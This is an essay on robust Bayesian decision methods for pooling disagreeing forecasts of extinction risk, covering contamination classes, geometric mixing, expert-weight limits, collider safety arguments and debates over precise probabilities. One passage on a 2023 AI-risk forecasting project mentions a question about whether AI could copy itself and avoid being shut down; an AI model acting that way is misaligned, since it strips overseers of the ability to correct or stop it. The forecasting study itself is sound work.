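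A defender can reply that the log scale is right because forecasters go wrong by factors, so an estimate that is off is about as plausibly ten times too low as ten times too high. I find this convincing for small hazards, but less so near the top of the range. Log odds behave almost exactly like log hazard when hazards are small, but they have no upper limit. A uniform distribution in log odds can start at −4 and extend far enough up to bring its mean hazard as close to 1 as one likes, even though it meets the single-peak requirement. Whether that requirement limits the mean hazard therefore depends on the analyst's choice between log hazard and log odds, and it is hard to see what evidence about extinction would favour one over the other.

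The defender could also include the doubt about scale in the class. Peña and Zamar (1993), in *On Bayesian Robustness*, show that changing the prior while keeping the parameter fixed is equivalent to keeping the prior and changing the parameter. On this view, someone who is unsure about the scale is unsure about the prior, and should widen Q to cover every scale they take seriously. That is honest, but it gives up most of the benefit, because the upper probability by 2100 returns to 5.9% once Q includes the scale of h.

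A more basic problem is that fixing the peak assumes the pool is right about the most likely value. The 25% forecast of the worried group in Karger's project corresponds to a constant annual hazard of roughly 0.4%. A distribution with its peak there is not in the class, although real people hold that view. The uniform distribution from −4 to 0 is in the class, although it implies a 54% risk by 2100 and probably has no supporters. Letting the peak move would not help, because the class would then include a spike at h = 1, which also has a single peak. Assuming a single peak in a known place is sensible for children's test scores, but much less so for a field that has split into camps.

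### Matching the forecasters' quantiles

Quantile limits avoid the problem of scale because they fix how much probability lies below a point, and a hazard is below one in 3,000 exactly when its base-10 logarithm is below −3.48. Moreno, Martinez and Cano (1996), in *Local Robustness and Influence for Contamination Classes of Prior Distributions*, divide the possible values into intervals and require every contaminant to give each interval the same probability as π0. The weight ε then expresses doubt only about how probability is distributed within the intervals.

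The pooled distribution in the hazard example puts about 4% of its weight on hazards above one in 3,000. The worst contaminant that matches this figure moves the 4% to h = 1 and the other 96% up to one in 3,000, so its mean is about 0.04. With ε = 5%, the upper probability is 0.21% for next year and 1.3% by 2100, lower than with any of the shape limits in the table. (For a bare yes-or-no event, the only probability to match is p0 itself, and doing so removes the ambiguity altogether.)

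That contaminant is peculiar because all its weight is at two points. Pericchi warns that quantile limits allow "very wild priors" unless one also limits their shape, and Sivaganesan (1991), in *Sensitivity of some posterior summaries when the prior is unimodal*, imposes both kinds of limit. Requiring a single peak at −4 on the log scale, together with the 4% quantile, lowers the worst mean to about 0.005.

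The 4% is the weak point because it comes from the same forecasters whose estimate is in doubt, and it concerns the part of the distribution they know least about. Moreno and colleagues accept that people are usually less sure of the tails of a prior than of its body, so they let ε differ between intervals. They suggest raising it from 0.1 in the body to 0.4 in the tails.

This works only if Q fixes the probability of each interval. With those values of ε, the hazard example keeps 0.9 × 96% + 0.6 × 4% = 88.8% of the pool's weight. A contaminant that matches the quantiles adds 0.1 × 96% + 0.4 × 4% = 11.2%, for a total of 100%. A contaminant with all its weight in the tail would add 40%, for an impossible total of 128.8%. Moreno and colleagues prove that if Q contains every distribution, ε has to be a single constant. So an analyst who wants to trust the pool more in some places than others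 has to restrict Q.

In their example, doubting only the tails of the prior narrows the range of answers. They test whether an unknown mean is zero or less, using a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. With an observation of 0 and ε = 20% everywhere, the range of the posterior probability is 0.21 wide. The width falls to 0.13 if they trust the middle half of the prior completely and set ε at 50% in the outer quarters, because the middle half has the most influence on the answer.

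The recommendation that steadied their example makes the extinction estimate much less steady, because almost all of the extinction risk is in the tail. With ε = 0.4 in the upper tail, a contaminant can put 0.4 × 4% = 1.6% of the total weight on certain catastrophe. The upper probability for next year is then about 1.6%, roughly eight times the figure with a constant ε of 5%.

Moreno and colleagues also show where more information would help. A new quantile narrows the range only if it splits an influential interval. In their example, adding any number of quantiles in the tails would not narrow it. When the observation was 1, adding one quantile in the middle reduced the width from 0.14 to about 0.08. For extinction, the equivalent would be to ask forecasters how much of that 4% lies above annual hazards of 1% or 10%, but forecasts of such unlikely events are hard to elicit.

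An analyst who trusts some limits more than others can use several classes at once, the subject of Bose's *Bayesian robustness with more than one class of contaminations* (1994). With two classes, the mixture is

π = (1 − ε₁ − ε₂)π0 + ε₁q₁ + ε₂q₂,

where q₁ comes from a narrow class and q₂ from a wide one. Suppose 4% goes to contaminants with a single peak at −4 on the log scale and 1% goes to any distribution whatever. The upper probability for next year is then 0.01% + 0.43% + 1% ≈ 1.4%, and over two-thirds of it comes from the 1% without limits. Several classes let the analyst be frank about doubting the shape limits, but even a little such doubt largely undoes them.

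An analysis of several risks at once, such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, also has to choose how to define a single peak. *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, a thesis that Berger supervised, considers several definitions of symmetry and unimodality for more than one dimension. For classes built from mixtures, it finds that the main difficulty is turning the available information into a suitable class.

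### Mixing odds instead of probabilities

The other approach leaves Q alone and changes how the contaminant combines with the pool. Al-Labadi, Fazeli Asl and Wang (2019), in *Measuring Bayesian Robustness Using Rényi Divergence*, compare the usual class with a geometric one, which they credit to Gelfand and Dey in 1991:

π = c · π0^(1 − ε) · q^ε

The constant c makes the total probability 1. For a yes-or-no event, this is a geometric pool of two forecasts with weights 1 − ε and ε. With p0 = 1%, q = 99% and ε = 5%, the odds are

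(1/99)^0.95 × 99^0.05 = 99^(−0.9) ≈ 0.016,

which is a probability of about 1.6%, against 5.9% for the linear mixture.

Making the contaminant even more extreme raises the geometric mixture only slowly. At q = 99.9999%, the mixture is still only 2.5%, and it reaches 5.9% only if the contaminant gives humanity about one chance in 70 trillion of surviving. Geometric mixing therefore looks like a good way to take pessimists' views into account without letting them determine the result.

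But a geometric pool still lets an extreme contaminant determine the mixture. Just as q = 0% forces the mixture to 0%, q = 100% has infinite odds and forces it to 100%. If Q contains every distribution, the geometric class therefore runs from 0% to 100% for any positive ε, far wider than the linear class's 0.95% to 5.95%. An analyst has to cap the contaminant's probability somewhere below certainty, but the result is not very sensitive to the exact cap. Moving it from 99% to 99.9999% raises the upper probability only from 1.6% to 2.5%.

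Geometric mixing can give a contaminant more influence than linear mixing does. Al-Labadi and colleagues measure how quickly the posterior starts to move as ε rises from zero. For the linear class, this depends on how much the ratio q/π0 varies, and for the geometric class, on how much the logarithm of that ratio varies. Taking the logarithm reduces the effect of very large ratios but increases the effect of ratios close to zero. In one of their examples, a coin lands heads 11 times in 20 tosses, the prior has a mean of 25% heads, and the contaminant concentrates more tightly around the same mean. The geometric class is then about nine times as sensitive as the linear one, because the contaminant assigns almost no probability to the values that the data support. Similarly, a confident optimist about extinction can lower a geometric mixture more than a linear one. A contaminant of one in a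 million lowers the 1% estimate to about 0.63% under geometric mixing, but only to 0.95% under linear mixing.

### Neighborhoods defined by distance

One can also include every distribution within some distance of π0, without specifying contaminants. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With a limit of 5 percentage points, a 1% risk can be anything from 0% to 6%. A 99% forecast is far outside this neighborhood, but a mixture with 95% of the weight on π0 and 5% on that forecast is inside, so a near-certain alternative has almost the same influence as in the linear class.

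That limit on the damage applies before any data arrive. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2013) show that a model can be arbitrarily close to the true data-generating distribution in total variation and still make the largest possible prediction error after conditioning on data of finite precision. They prove the same for models that match any finite number of features of the true distribution, which is also a problem for quantile limits. In *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*, Owhadi and Scovel (2015) give an example in which a strong constraint on the probability of the data makes the method robust but stops it from learning.

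Kullback-Leibler divergence depends on the ratios between probabilities. The divergence of a probability p from the pooled estimate p0 is

p ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0)).

Moving from 1% to 5.95% gives a Kullback-Leibler divergence of about 0.058, which by the calibration in Al-Labadi and colleagues is like the gap between a fair coin and one that lands heads 67% of the time. Moving from 1% to 99% gives about 4.5. With the limit fixed at 0.058, lowering the pooled estimate to 0.1% lowers the upper probability to about 2.5%, but only to 5.095% in the linear class. A low pooled estimate therefore has a good deal more influence on the upper probability in a Kullback-Leibler neighborhood.

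A Kullback-Leibler neighborhood also excludes any distribution that gives probability to something the pool rules out. If π0 gives no probability to annual hazards above 10%, then any distribution that gives them some probability, however little, has infinite divergence from π0 and is outside the neighborhood. Total variation and linear contamination would both allow some probability there. Someone who worries that the forecasters have overlooked a way for humanity to die out would want the neighborhood to include such distributions.

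## Using forecasts that people hold as the alternatives

Another way to keep absurd distributions out of Q is to fill it only with forecasts that people have made. Every alternative then has someone who can explain it and answer objections. The analyst can also ask that person how the risk would change if, say, a government funded a safety programme. Nobody can answer that question for a distribution invented to satisfy a shape limit. The analyst also doesn't have to choose between hazard and log hazard, because a forecaster who gives a 25% risk by 2100 has given the same forecast on either scale.

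Defenders of the unrestricted class point out that using only forecasts people hold leaves out the case in which everybody is wrong. So this approach suits someone who thinks the pool's most likely mistake is giving too little weight to a minority who are right, but not someone who worries about dangers no forecaster has thought of.

### Trimming is contamination in reverse

Analysts often trim a pool, which means dropping its most extreme forecasts before averaging. Suppose that forecaster j has weight w in a linear pool. The other weights add up to 1 − w, so dividing each of them by 1 − w gives a proper pool of the remaining forecasters. The full pool is therefore

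Σ wᵢpᵢ = (1 − w) × Σ [wᵢ/(1 − w)]pᵢ + w·pⱼ,

where the sum on the right runs over everyone except j. In words, the full pool is 1 − w times the pool without j, plus w times j's own forecast. That is the contamination formula, with the trimmed pool as π0, j's forecast as q and ε = w.

If 19 forecasters say 1% and one says 99%, their equally weighted mean is (19 × 1% + 99%)/20 = 5.9%. Without the outlier the mean is 1%, and contaminating it with the outlier's forecast at ε = 1/20 also gives 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.9%. So when an analyst moves the outlier from the pool into Q, the old mean stays in the class and becomes its upper probability.

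An analyst who adds the outlier to Q without removing them from the pool counts them twice. The outlier's total weight can then reach 0.95 × 5% + 5% = 9.75%, and the upper probability rises to 10.6%. Ellsberg's critic complained about this sort of double counting, which the analyst can avoid here by trimming the outlier from the pool first.

The identity also holds for groups of forecasters. If the analyst drops one forecaster from each end of the twenty, the trimmed pool is still 1%, and the two dropped forecasts average 50%. Contaminating the trimmed pool with that average at ε = 1/10 gives 0.9% + 5% = 5.9%.

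However, the identity holds only for linear pools, and the 1% in the running example is the superforecasters' median. The median of the twenty forecasts is 1% with or without the outlier, and their geometric pool is about 1.6%. Contaminating either kind of pool with the outlier's forecast can give that person more influence than they had before. The effect of a given ε also depends on the size of the panel. In an equal-weight pool of 169 people, the number in the 2022 tournament, each person has a weight of about 0.6%. If ε is 5% and all of it goes to one person's forecast, that person gains more than eight times an equal share.

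### Limiting how far the weights can move

One can also keep everybody in the pool and vary their weights. Athanassoglou and Bosetti (2014), in *Setting environmental policy when experts disagree*, start from an equal-weight average of N experts and allow any weights p₁ … pₙ (with n = N) that satisfy

√[ Σ (pᵢ − 1/N)² ] ≤ b.

The left side is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the chosen weights and equal weights. With b = 0, only the equal-weight average remains. With b = √((N − 1)/N), every possible weighting is allowed, including all the weight on one expert. In between, b limits the total weight of any group. For a group of k experts, the limit is

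k/N + b√(k(N − k)/N),

or 1 if that is smaller.

For each option, they calculate the lowest and highest expected utility that the permitted weights can produce. The option's score is α times the lowest plus 1 − α times the highest, where α measures pessimism. Maxmin is the case α = 1. They don't think there is a single correct b or α, and they recommend checking a range of both. For readers who reject ambiguity aversion, they offer the model as a sensitivity analysis that tests whether the recommendation from equal weights is fragile.

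The contamination class fits inside this set. If the analyst keeps a share 1 − ε of the equal-weight pool and distributes ε among the experts in proportions s₁ … sₙ, expert i's weight becomes (1 − ε)/N + εsᵢ. This differs from 1/N by ε(sᵢ − 1/N), so the distance from equal weights is ε times the distance between s and equal weights. That second distance is greatest when s puts everything on one expert, where it equals √((N − 1)/N). All contaminations by mixtures of the N experts therefore satisfy the limit with

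b = ε√((N − 1)/N).

With three experts, the permitted weights form a disc if b is small, and the contamination class is a triangle inside it whose corners touch the edge.

The parts of the disc outside the triangle can change the range a lot. For the twenty forecasters and ε = 5%, b is about 0.049. Contamination of the full pool gives a range of 5.7% to 10.6%, while Athanassoglou and Bosetti's set gives 1.2% to 10.6%. The lower ends differ because contamination reduces each forecaster's weight by at most a twentieth, so the outlier keeps a weight of at least 4.75%, while the Euclidean limit allows it to fall to 0.25%. The Euclidean limit also allows large groups to gain more weight. Half of the twenty forecasters could have 61% of the weight between them, compared with 52.5% under contamination.

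Both sets are centred on the average, so the choice of centre matters. Gajdos, Hayashi and colleagues (2008), in *Attitude toward imprecise information*, derive a similar formula for someone who is told only that the true distribution lies in some set. Under their axioms, the person shrinks the set towards a central point, keeping weight 1 − ε on that point and ε on the set. For an interval of probabilities, the central point is the midpoint. If the interval runs from 1% to 99%, the centre is 50%, and with ε = 5% the range is 47.55% to 52.45%. The centre would still be 50% if nineteen of twenty forecasters were at one end and only one at the other. One axiom requires that only the set's shape matter, not its location. This is sensible for someone with no idea which part of the set is likelier, but the forecasts of twenty people are at least some evidence about that.

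### Fourteen solar experts

Athanassoglou and Bosetti applied their model to European Union spending on solar energy research. In a survey in 2010 and 2011, 16 European experts gave probabilities for what solar electricity would cost in 2030 under three policies: keeping research spending at its current level (165 million dollars over five years), raising it by 50%, or doubling it. Two experts gave answers that broke the laws of probability, which left 14.

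The experts' solar forecasts depend on the action, which is unusual in formal decision theory. Athanassoglou and Bosetti contrast them with climate sensitivity, the physical quantity that links greenhouse gases to warming, which no policy can change. Extinction forecasts are more like the solar forecasts, at least for risks that people create.

They used an economic model to turn each future cost into a benefit for Europe, then subtracted the cost of the research. The table gives expected net payoffs in billions of dollars. The last two columns allow any weights on the 14 experts.

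| Research spending | Equal weights | Worst weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 1.36 | −3.67 | 22.7 |
| Up 50% | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| Doubled | about 20 | −7.35 | 70.9 |

Each of the worst payoffs is the cost of the research, because at least one expert saw practically no chance that the spending would make solar power cheap enough to bring a benefit.

Doubling spending was best for a very wide range of b and α. The current level was best only when both were very high, and the 50% increase was never best. The experts disagreed less about the cost of solar power if spending doubled, but the range of payoffs was widest at that level because small differences in cost matter most when solar power is already cheap.

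The figures in the table also imply that maxmin over a contamination class would favor doubling. With ε = 5%, doubling has a lowest expected payoff of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 7.35 ≈ 18.6, against 1.1 for the current level. The current level would be better only if ε were above about 84%. Disagreement therefore does little to weaken the case for doubling, mainly because the worst outcome is a wasted research budget, which is much less bad than extinction.

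The choice of experts mattered more than their weights. Most subsets of the panel gave a similar result, but if the survey had reached only experts 4, 6 and 9, doubling would never have been best.

Athanassoglou and Bosetti raise a further objection in a footnote. Suppose one expert is sure that a container of water is freezing, another is sure that it is boiling, and one of them must be right. They say that with a small b, every permitted distribution implies tepid water. That isn't quite right for a linear pool, which gives about half its probability to freezing, half to boiling and none to tepid. Only the average temperature is tepid. Similarly, the 5.9% mixture can describe a 95% chance that the 1% forecasters are right and a 5% chance that the outlier is, rather than a world of moderate danger. But the footnote does identify a real limitation, which is that with a small b or ε, no member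 of the set is anywhere near as confident as either expert.

### How high do the forecasts go?

An obvious source of alternatives is the 22-person project that Karger described. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that it ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The organisers expected the 11 concerned participants to put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. They found these participants through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then through a wider search for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

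| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, start | 0.1% | 0.0000001% to 3% |
| Sceptics, end | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, start | 25% | 4% to 65% |
| Concerned, end | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said they did so because of how policymakers and the public had reacted to AI, so even this small convergence was partly a response to the news.

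Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. The participants also found little that would settle it soon. One of their best questions was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, and they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after more intelligent ones arrived.

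There is good reason to include both groups in Q, because each has a considered position and neither could show that the other had made a simple error. The groups also agreed more than their medians suggest. One sceptic wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put a 30% chance on at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI, compared with 40% for the concerned group.

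With the pool at 1% and ε = 5%, the highest forecast at the start, 65%, gives an upper probability of 0.95% + 3.25% = 4.2%. By the end, the highest forecast was 55% and the upper probability would be 3.7%. (These figures mix slightly different events. The project asked only about AI, but it also counted a collapse that lasts a million years, while the tournament's 1% is for extinction from any cause.)

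Nobody in the project was close to certain of catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares are close to certain that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but only if someone builds it with present methods. To turn that into a forecast for 2100, an analyst has to add a probability that someone will. The concerned group put an 88% chance on AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the sceptics put it at 90%. Suppose that such AI would count as superhuman in the book's sense, that its builders would use present methods, and that 99% is a fair rendering of "would kill everyone". The forecast is then 0.88 × 99% ≈ 87%, and the upper probability is about 5.3%. The analyst makes all three assumptions, so Yudkowsky and Soares might reject the 87%, and it would be better to ask them for their forecast.

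The concerned group can't substitute for them either. If existential catastrophe from AI requires AI that powerful, then a 20% risk and an 88% chance of such AI imply a risk of roughly 23% once it exists. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but it is far below 99%.

### Three rules for admission

The analyst still needs a rule for deciding whose forecasts to admit. The table applies three possible rules to the running example. The first two rows assume that no forecast in Q is below 1%.

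| Rule | Lowest and highest in Q | Lower probability | Upper probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit any sincere view | 1%, 99% | 1% | 5.9% |
| Cap q at 50% | 1%, 50% | 1% | 3.45% |
| Admit extremes at both ends | 0.0001%, 99% | 0.95% | 5.9% |

Allowing any sincere view as an alternative spares the analyst from judging whose opinion is respectable, but it makes the upper probability depend on how many people the analyst asks. Suppose one person in a hundred is almost certain of catastrophe. A random panel of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one of them, and a panel of 200 has an 87% chance. Enlarging the panel tends to raise its highest forecast but not its mean. If the analyst asks enough people, somebody will sincerely say 100%, and the upper probability will be the same as in the unrestricted class.

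It is also hard to check whether a forecast is sincere. A forecaster who believes the risk is 25% but reports 99% raises the upper probability from 2.2% to 5.9%. Honest mistakes can have the same effect. In the 2023 project, one sceptic changed a forecast only to correct a typing error.

Capping q at 50% gives an upper probability of 0.95% + 2.5% = 3.45%, and each ten-point change in the cap changes that result by half a percentage point. The advantage of a cap is that exaggerating beyond it has no effect. But this cap assumes that nobody could be right to think catastrophe more likely than survival, and, like the quantile limits, it needs a justification that doesn't come from the pool itself.

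It also matters whether the analyst excludes forecasts above the cap or lowers them to it. With a 50% cap, excluding them means that a forecast of 49% counts fully and one of 51% doesn't count at all. Lowering them produces opinions that nobody holds and can remove information needed for a decision. For example, if a forecaster puts the risk at 99% without a safety programme and 60% with it, capping changes both figures to 50%, and the programme appears to do nothing.

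The range around a small risk remains as lopsided as before even if an analyst who includes someone at 99% also includes the most confident optimist, as seems only fair. If the pooled estimate is 1%, a forecast of 99% moves the linear mixture 98 times as far as a forecast of zero does.

The two ends can balance if the analyst mixes odds. A 99% forecast has odds 99² times those of the pool, so the forecast that balances it has odds 99² times lower than the pool's, or about one in a million. This was also the lowest forecast at the end of the 2023 project. With geometric mixing at ε = 5%, the two forecasts move the estimate up and down by the same factor, about 1.6. Admitting both ends is therefore fair under either kind of mixing, but it doesn't limit the pessimist's influence in either case.

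An analyst who wants that restraint without changing anyone's forecast could require each contaminant to be the average of at least a tenth of the panel. With 19 forecasters at 1% and one at 99%, the most pessimistic pair averages 50%, so the upper probability is 3.45%, the same as with the cap. A second forecaster at 99% would raise it to 5.9%. This requirement also deals with the problem of panel size. If two people out of 200 are at 99% and the rest are at 1%, the most pessimistic twenty average 10.8%, and the upper probability is about 1.5%. But a very small minority with a good argument would have little influence, and the chance that such a minority is right was a main reason for putting people's actual forecasts in Q.

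## Averaging over the alternatives instead of taking the worst

Averaging a tenth of the panel is a compromise between using the worst forecast and using the mean. A precise Bayesian, who represents every kind of uncertainty with a single probability, averages over all the possibilities. On this view, if the pooled forecast has a chance ε of failing, the analyst should estimate how likely a catastrophe is in that case, average that estimate with the pooled one, giving it weight ε, and choose the option with the highest expected utility. Doubt about the forecast then needs no separate decision rule, because probability theory already covers it.

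An analyst considering several alternatives can give each a weight and use their mean. Expected utility is the same whether the risk is a flat 50% or has an even chance of being 0% or 100%, so averaging reduces the set Q to a single distribution, however many it contained.

### When the argument behind an estimate is wrong

In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg imagine a report that puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Its authors may have made a mistake, so they have really given the probability of catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument, and write P(X | A) for the probability of X given A. Then

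P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure. Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand is optimistic for the chance of a flaw, given how often journals retract papers.

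When the reported risk is tiny, doubt about the report raises the total, because almost any value of P(X | not A) is higher than the reported figure. A flaw could also mean that the risk is lower than the report claims, so doubt lowers the total when a report is nearly certain of disaster.

The decomposition also applies to doubts about the decomposition itself. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and that one should take the report at face value. Averaging still gives a probability of about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

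"Probing the Improbable" splits P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, into the chance that the background theory is adequate, the chance that the model is adequate given the theory, and the chance that the calculations are correct. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

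### The collider case

Ord and colleagues' main example is the fear that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, for instance by creating a black hole or "strange matter" that converts ordinary matter into more of itself. An influential analysis of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had a 0.3% chance of containing an error, which is over a million times the risk it reported.

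The analysis did have a flaw. It relied partly on the fact that natural cosmic-ray collisions have not destroyed the Earth or the stars we see, but any observer must live somewhere that survived, however dangerous such collisions are. Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original, so a flawed argument can still reach a reassuring and true conclusion.

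For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva, the physicists Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments in sequence:

- Several physical theories imply that any black holes would quickly evaporate.
- Even if they didn't evaporate, they probably couldn't shed their electric charge, as they would have to for collider-made black holes to be dangerous when natural ones are harmless.
- Even if they were stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to matter or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can see.

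Each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails, which lowers the chance that all of them are wrong. Giddings and Mangano published no probability of disaster, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano gave a figure below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. A figure that small hardly affects the total risk. If the arguments had one chance in 10,000 of failing, and disaster then had one chance in a million, the total would be 10⁻¹⁰ whether Mangano's figure was 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

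Ord and colleagues then ask what would make the LHC acceptable. They suppose, for illustration, that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster must then stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety arguments have a one in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flaw must be below 0.15%. They say it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument, but admit that "we really have very little idea" what that probability is.

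In this last step, Ord and colleagues calculate how low P(X | not A) would have to be and put the burden of proof on whoever wants to run the machine. They never choose a value for it, so they aren't averaging. Their approach is closer in spirit to a cautious rule than to the expected utility theory behind their equation.

### One contaminant

If A now means that the pool is sound, then P(X | A) is the pooled estimate p0, P(not A) is ε, and P(X | not A) is the probability q(X) that the contaminant gives to catastrophe. The decomposition becomes

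P(X) = (1 − ε)p0 + ε·q(X),

which is contamination with a single distribution in Q. With p0 at 1%, ε at 5% and a 50% contaminant, the result is 0.95% + 2.5% = 3.45%. A 50% cap gave the same number earlier, but as the upper end of a range. Here it is the probability of catastrophe, and the analyst acts on it as on any other.

Most of the increase comes from the size of ε. If ε were 1 in 1,000, the same contaminant would raise the estimate only from 1% to about 1.05%.

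A physicist's calculation in a safety report gives the risk assuming the physics is right, whereas a forecaster who says 1% is supposed to have already allowed for the chance of being wrong. Adding a contaminant to a pool of forecasts may therefore count that doubt twice. Ord and colleagues respond that no argument can fully include the chance that it is wrong. That probably holds for forecasters too, but the ε for a pool should then cover only the doubt they left out.

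### The case for averaging

If Q contains only one distribution, each option has only one expected utility, which is both the lowest and the average. Maxmin and expected utility therefore rank the options the same way. A precise Bayesian can accept the maxmin formula and object only to letting Q contain more than one distribution.

The argument from independence is more substantial. Under Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, if two options have the same outcome in some state of the world, that outcome should not affect which option is better. The usual preferences in Ellsberg's three-colour urn violate this principle, because the preference for betting on red over yellow reverses when both bets also pay on black.

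Maxmin can produce the same reversal for existential risk. In an example with invented losses, a programme halves the damage from an AI disaster, has no effect on pandemics, and adds a loss of 2 units if no disaster happens. The pooled probabilities are 1% for an AI disaster, 1% for a pandemic and 98% for neither.

| | Loss in an AI disaster | Loss if neither happens | Maxmin loss, mild pandemic (0) | Maxmin loss, terrible pandemic (100) |
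|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 100 | 0 | 5.95 | 6.9 |
| Programme | 50 | 2 | 4.84 | 8.29 |

With ε = 5% and the unrestricted class, maxmin leads to funding the AI programme if pandemics are mild and rejecting it if they are terrible. Under averaging, a worse pandemic adds the same amount to both rows, so it can't change the choice.

A defender of maxmin can say that a cautious person wants protection against the worst case, and that the programme provides it only when the worst case is an AI disaster. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms permit this. But the programme prevents the same harm in both columns, and it seems odd for its merits to depend on a disease it does nothing about. The defender could remove the reversal by confining the contaminant to AI risk, but this assumes that the pool is right about pandemics.

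Averaging also gives bad outcomes no special treatment. Suppose the pooled estimate were 99% instead of 1%. With a 50% contaminant and ε = 5%, averaging lowers it to 96.55%, and someone who distrusts such a high estimate should presumably worry a little less. Maxmin would use the upper probability, 99.05%, to judge any option whose worst outcome is catastrophe. A maxmin user can fairly answer, as Ellsberg did, that the weight on catastrophe is not a belief, but then ε partly measures caution.

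### Which contaminant?

Anyone who averages over the alternatives still has to specify q, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. The table assumes that everyone agrees a programme would halve the risk, whatever its size. The last column gives the *break-even cost*, the highest cost at which the programme is still worth funding, as a percentage of the loss from catastrophe.

| Contaminant's probability | Averaged probability | Break-even cost |
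|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.95% | 0.475% |
| 10% | 1.45% | 0.725% |
| 50% | 3.45% | 1.725% |
| 90% | 5.45% | 2.725% |
| 100% | 5.95% | 2.975% |

Moving q from 10% to 90% nearly quadruples the averaged probability. Across all values of q, the averaged probability covers the same range as the unrestricted class, and averaging picks one point in that range.

If q is set by spreading probability evenly because nothing favours any outcome, the result depends on how the possibilities are listed. Listing only catastrophe and survival makes q 50%, while listing survival and catastrophe from AI, a pandemic or nuclear war as four separate outcomes makes q 75% and the estimate 4.7%. The result also depends on the scale used for the annual hazard, as an even spread gives an estimate of about 3.6% on the logarithmic scale and 5.9% on the linear one. Without further information, there is no reason to prefer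 any of these choices.

A good forecasting record doesn't help much either, because q is the risk in exactly those cases where the forecasters' methods have failed.

### DiGiovanni's argument against precise values

In *Cluelessness* (2026), Anthony DiGiovanni turns the complaint about arbitrariness into a general argument about impartial altruism, which counts everyone's welfare equally wherever and whenever they live. He argues that preferring one action to another on impartial grounds requires a reason to expect that an idealised version of oneself, able to add up all the consequences, would find it better. Someone whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no such reason, and any precise expected value or "best guess" they give is arbitrary. DiGiovanni thinks our understanding is that coarse, since many consequences have not occurred to us. He concludes that impartial altruism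 gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other, although honesty, compassion and other values can still do so.

He considers a preference justified only if one option is better on *every* reasonable way of filling in the details, a rule philosophers call maximality, so his conclusion doesn't support maxmin. If the programme in the table costs 1% of the loss, it is worth funding at the upper probability but not at the lower one. It is therefore worth funding under maxmin, and under averaging with a 50% contaminant but not with a 10% one. Maximality over the unrestricted class doesn't favour either choice.

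DiGiovanni's criticism also extends beyond extinction forecasts. Extinction is easy to define, so an analyst might accept 3.45% as its probability and still have no idea whether preventing it makes the distant future better. When Greaves and MacAskill object that unawareness is no worse than ordinary uncertainty, he replies that with ordinary uncertainty we can at least specify the outcomes. We can specify them when the question is whether humans die out by 2100.

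Several other objections concern whether one needs a single number. Soares argues that we always have to choose something, and that when we do, we must turn our uncertainty into a decision. DiGiovanni answers that having to choose is no reason to choose A rather than B. This seems right, since a person at an unmarked fork has to turn left or right but learns nothing about the roads from having to choose.

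Lewis and Shulman say that precise probabilities lead to better decisions. DiGiovanni thinks this argument is circular, because "better" already means better on average under some precise distribution. His objection is weaker for forecasts that people can score. Lewis points out that forecasters' guesses on hard geopolitical questions beat chance, which is evidence about the pooled estimate p0 on anyone's definition of "better", but much weaker evidence about the contaminating distribution q.

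Another objection, the money pump, is that someone with gaps in their preferences could accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. DiGiovanni says this assumes that past choices can't affect what one should choose now, which he finds less plausible than his own premises. Maxmin also has a related problem with consistency over time. DiGiovanni admits that his original series of posts doesn't directly address the objection that refusing to compare options violates plausible principles of deferring to a better-informed self.

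MacAskill suggests that unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Ord and colleagues respond similarly to critics who say that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil. They reply that not dropping it seems just as likely to end the world. That is hard to dispute for pencils, but DiGiovanni denies that the same balance holds for large interventions, since not knowing whether the unknown effects are good or bad on balance is no evidence that they cancel exactly.

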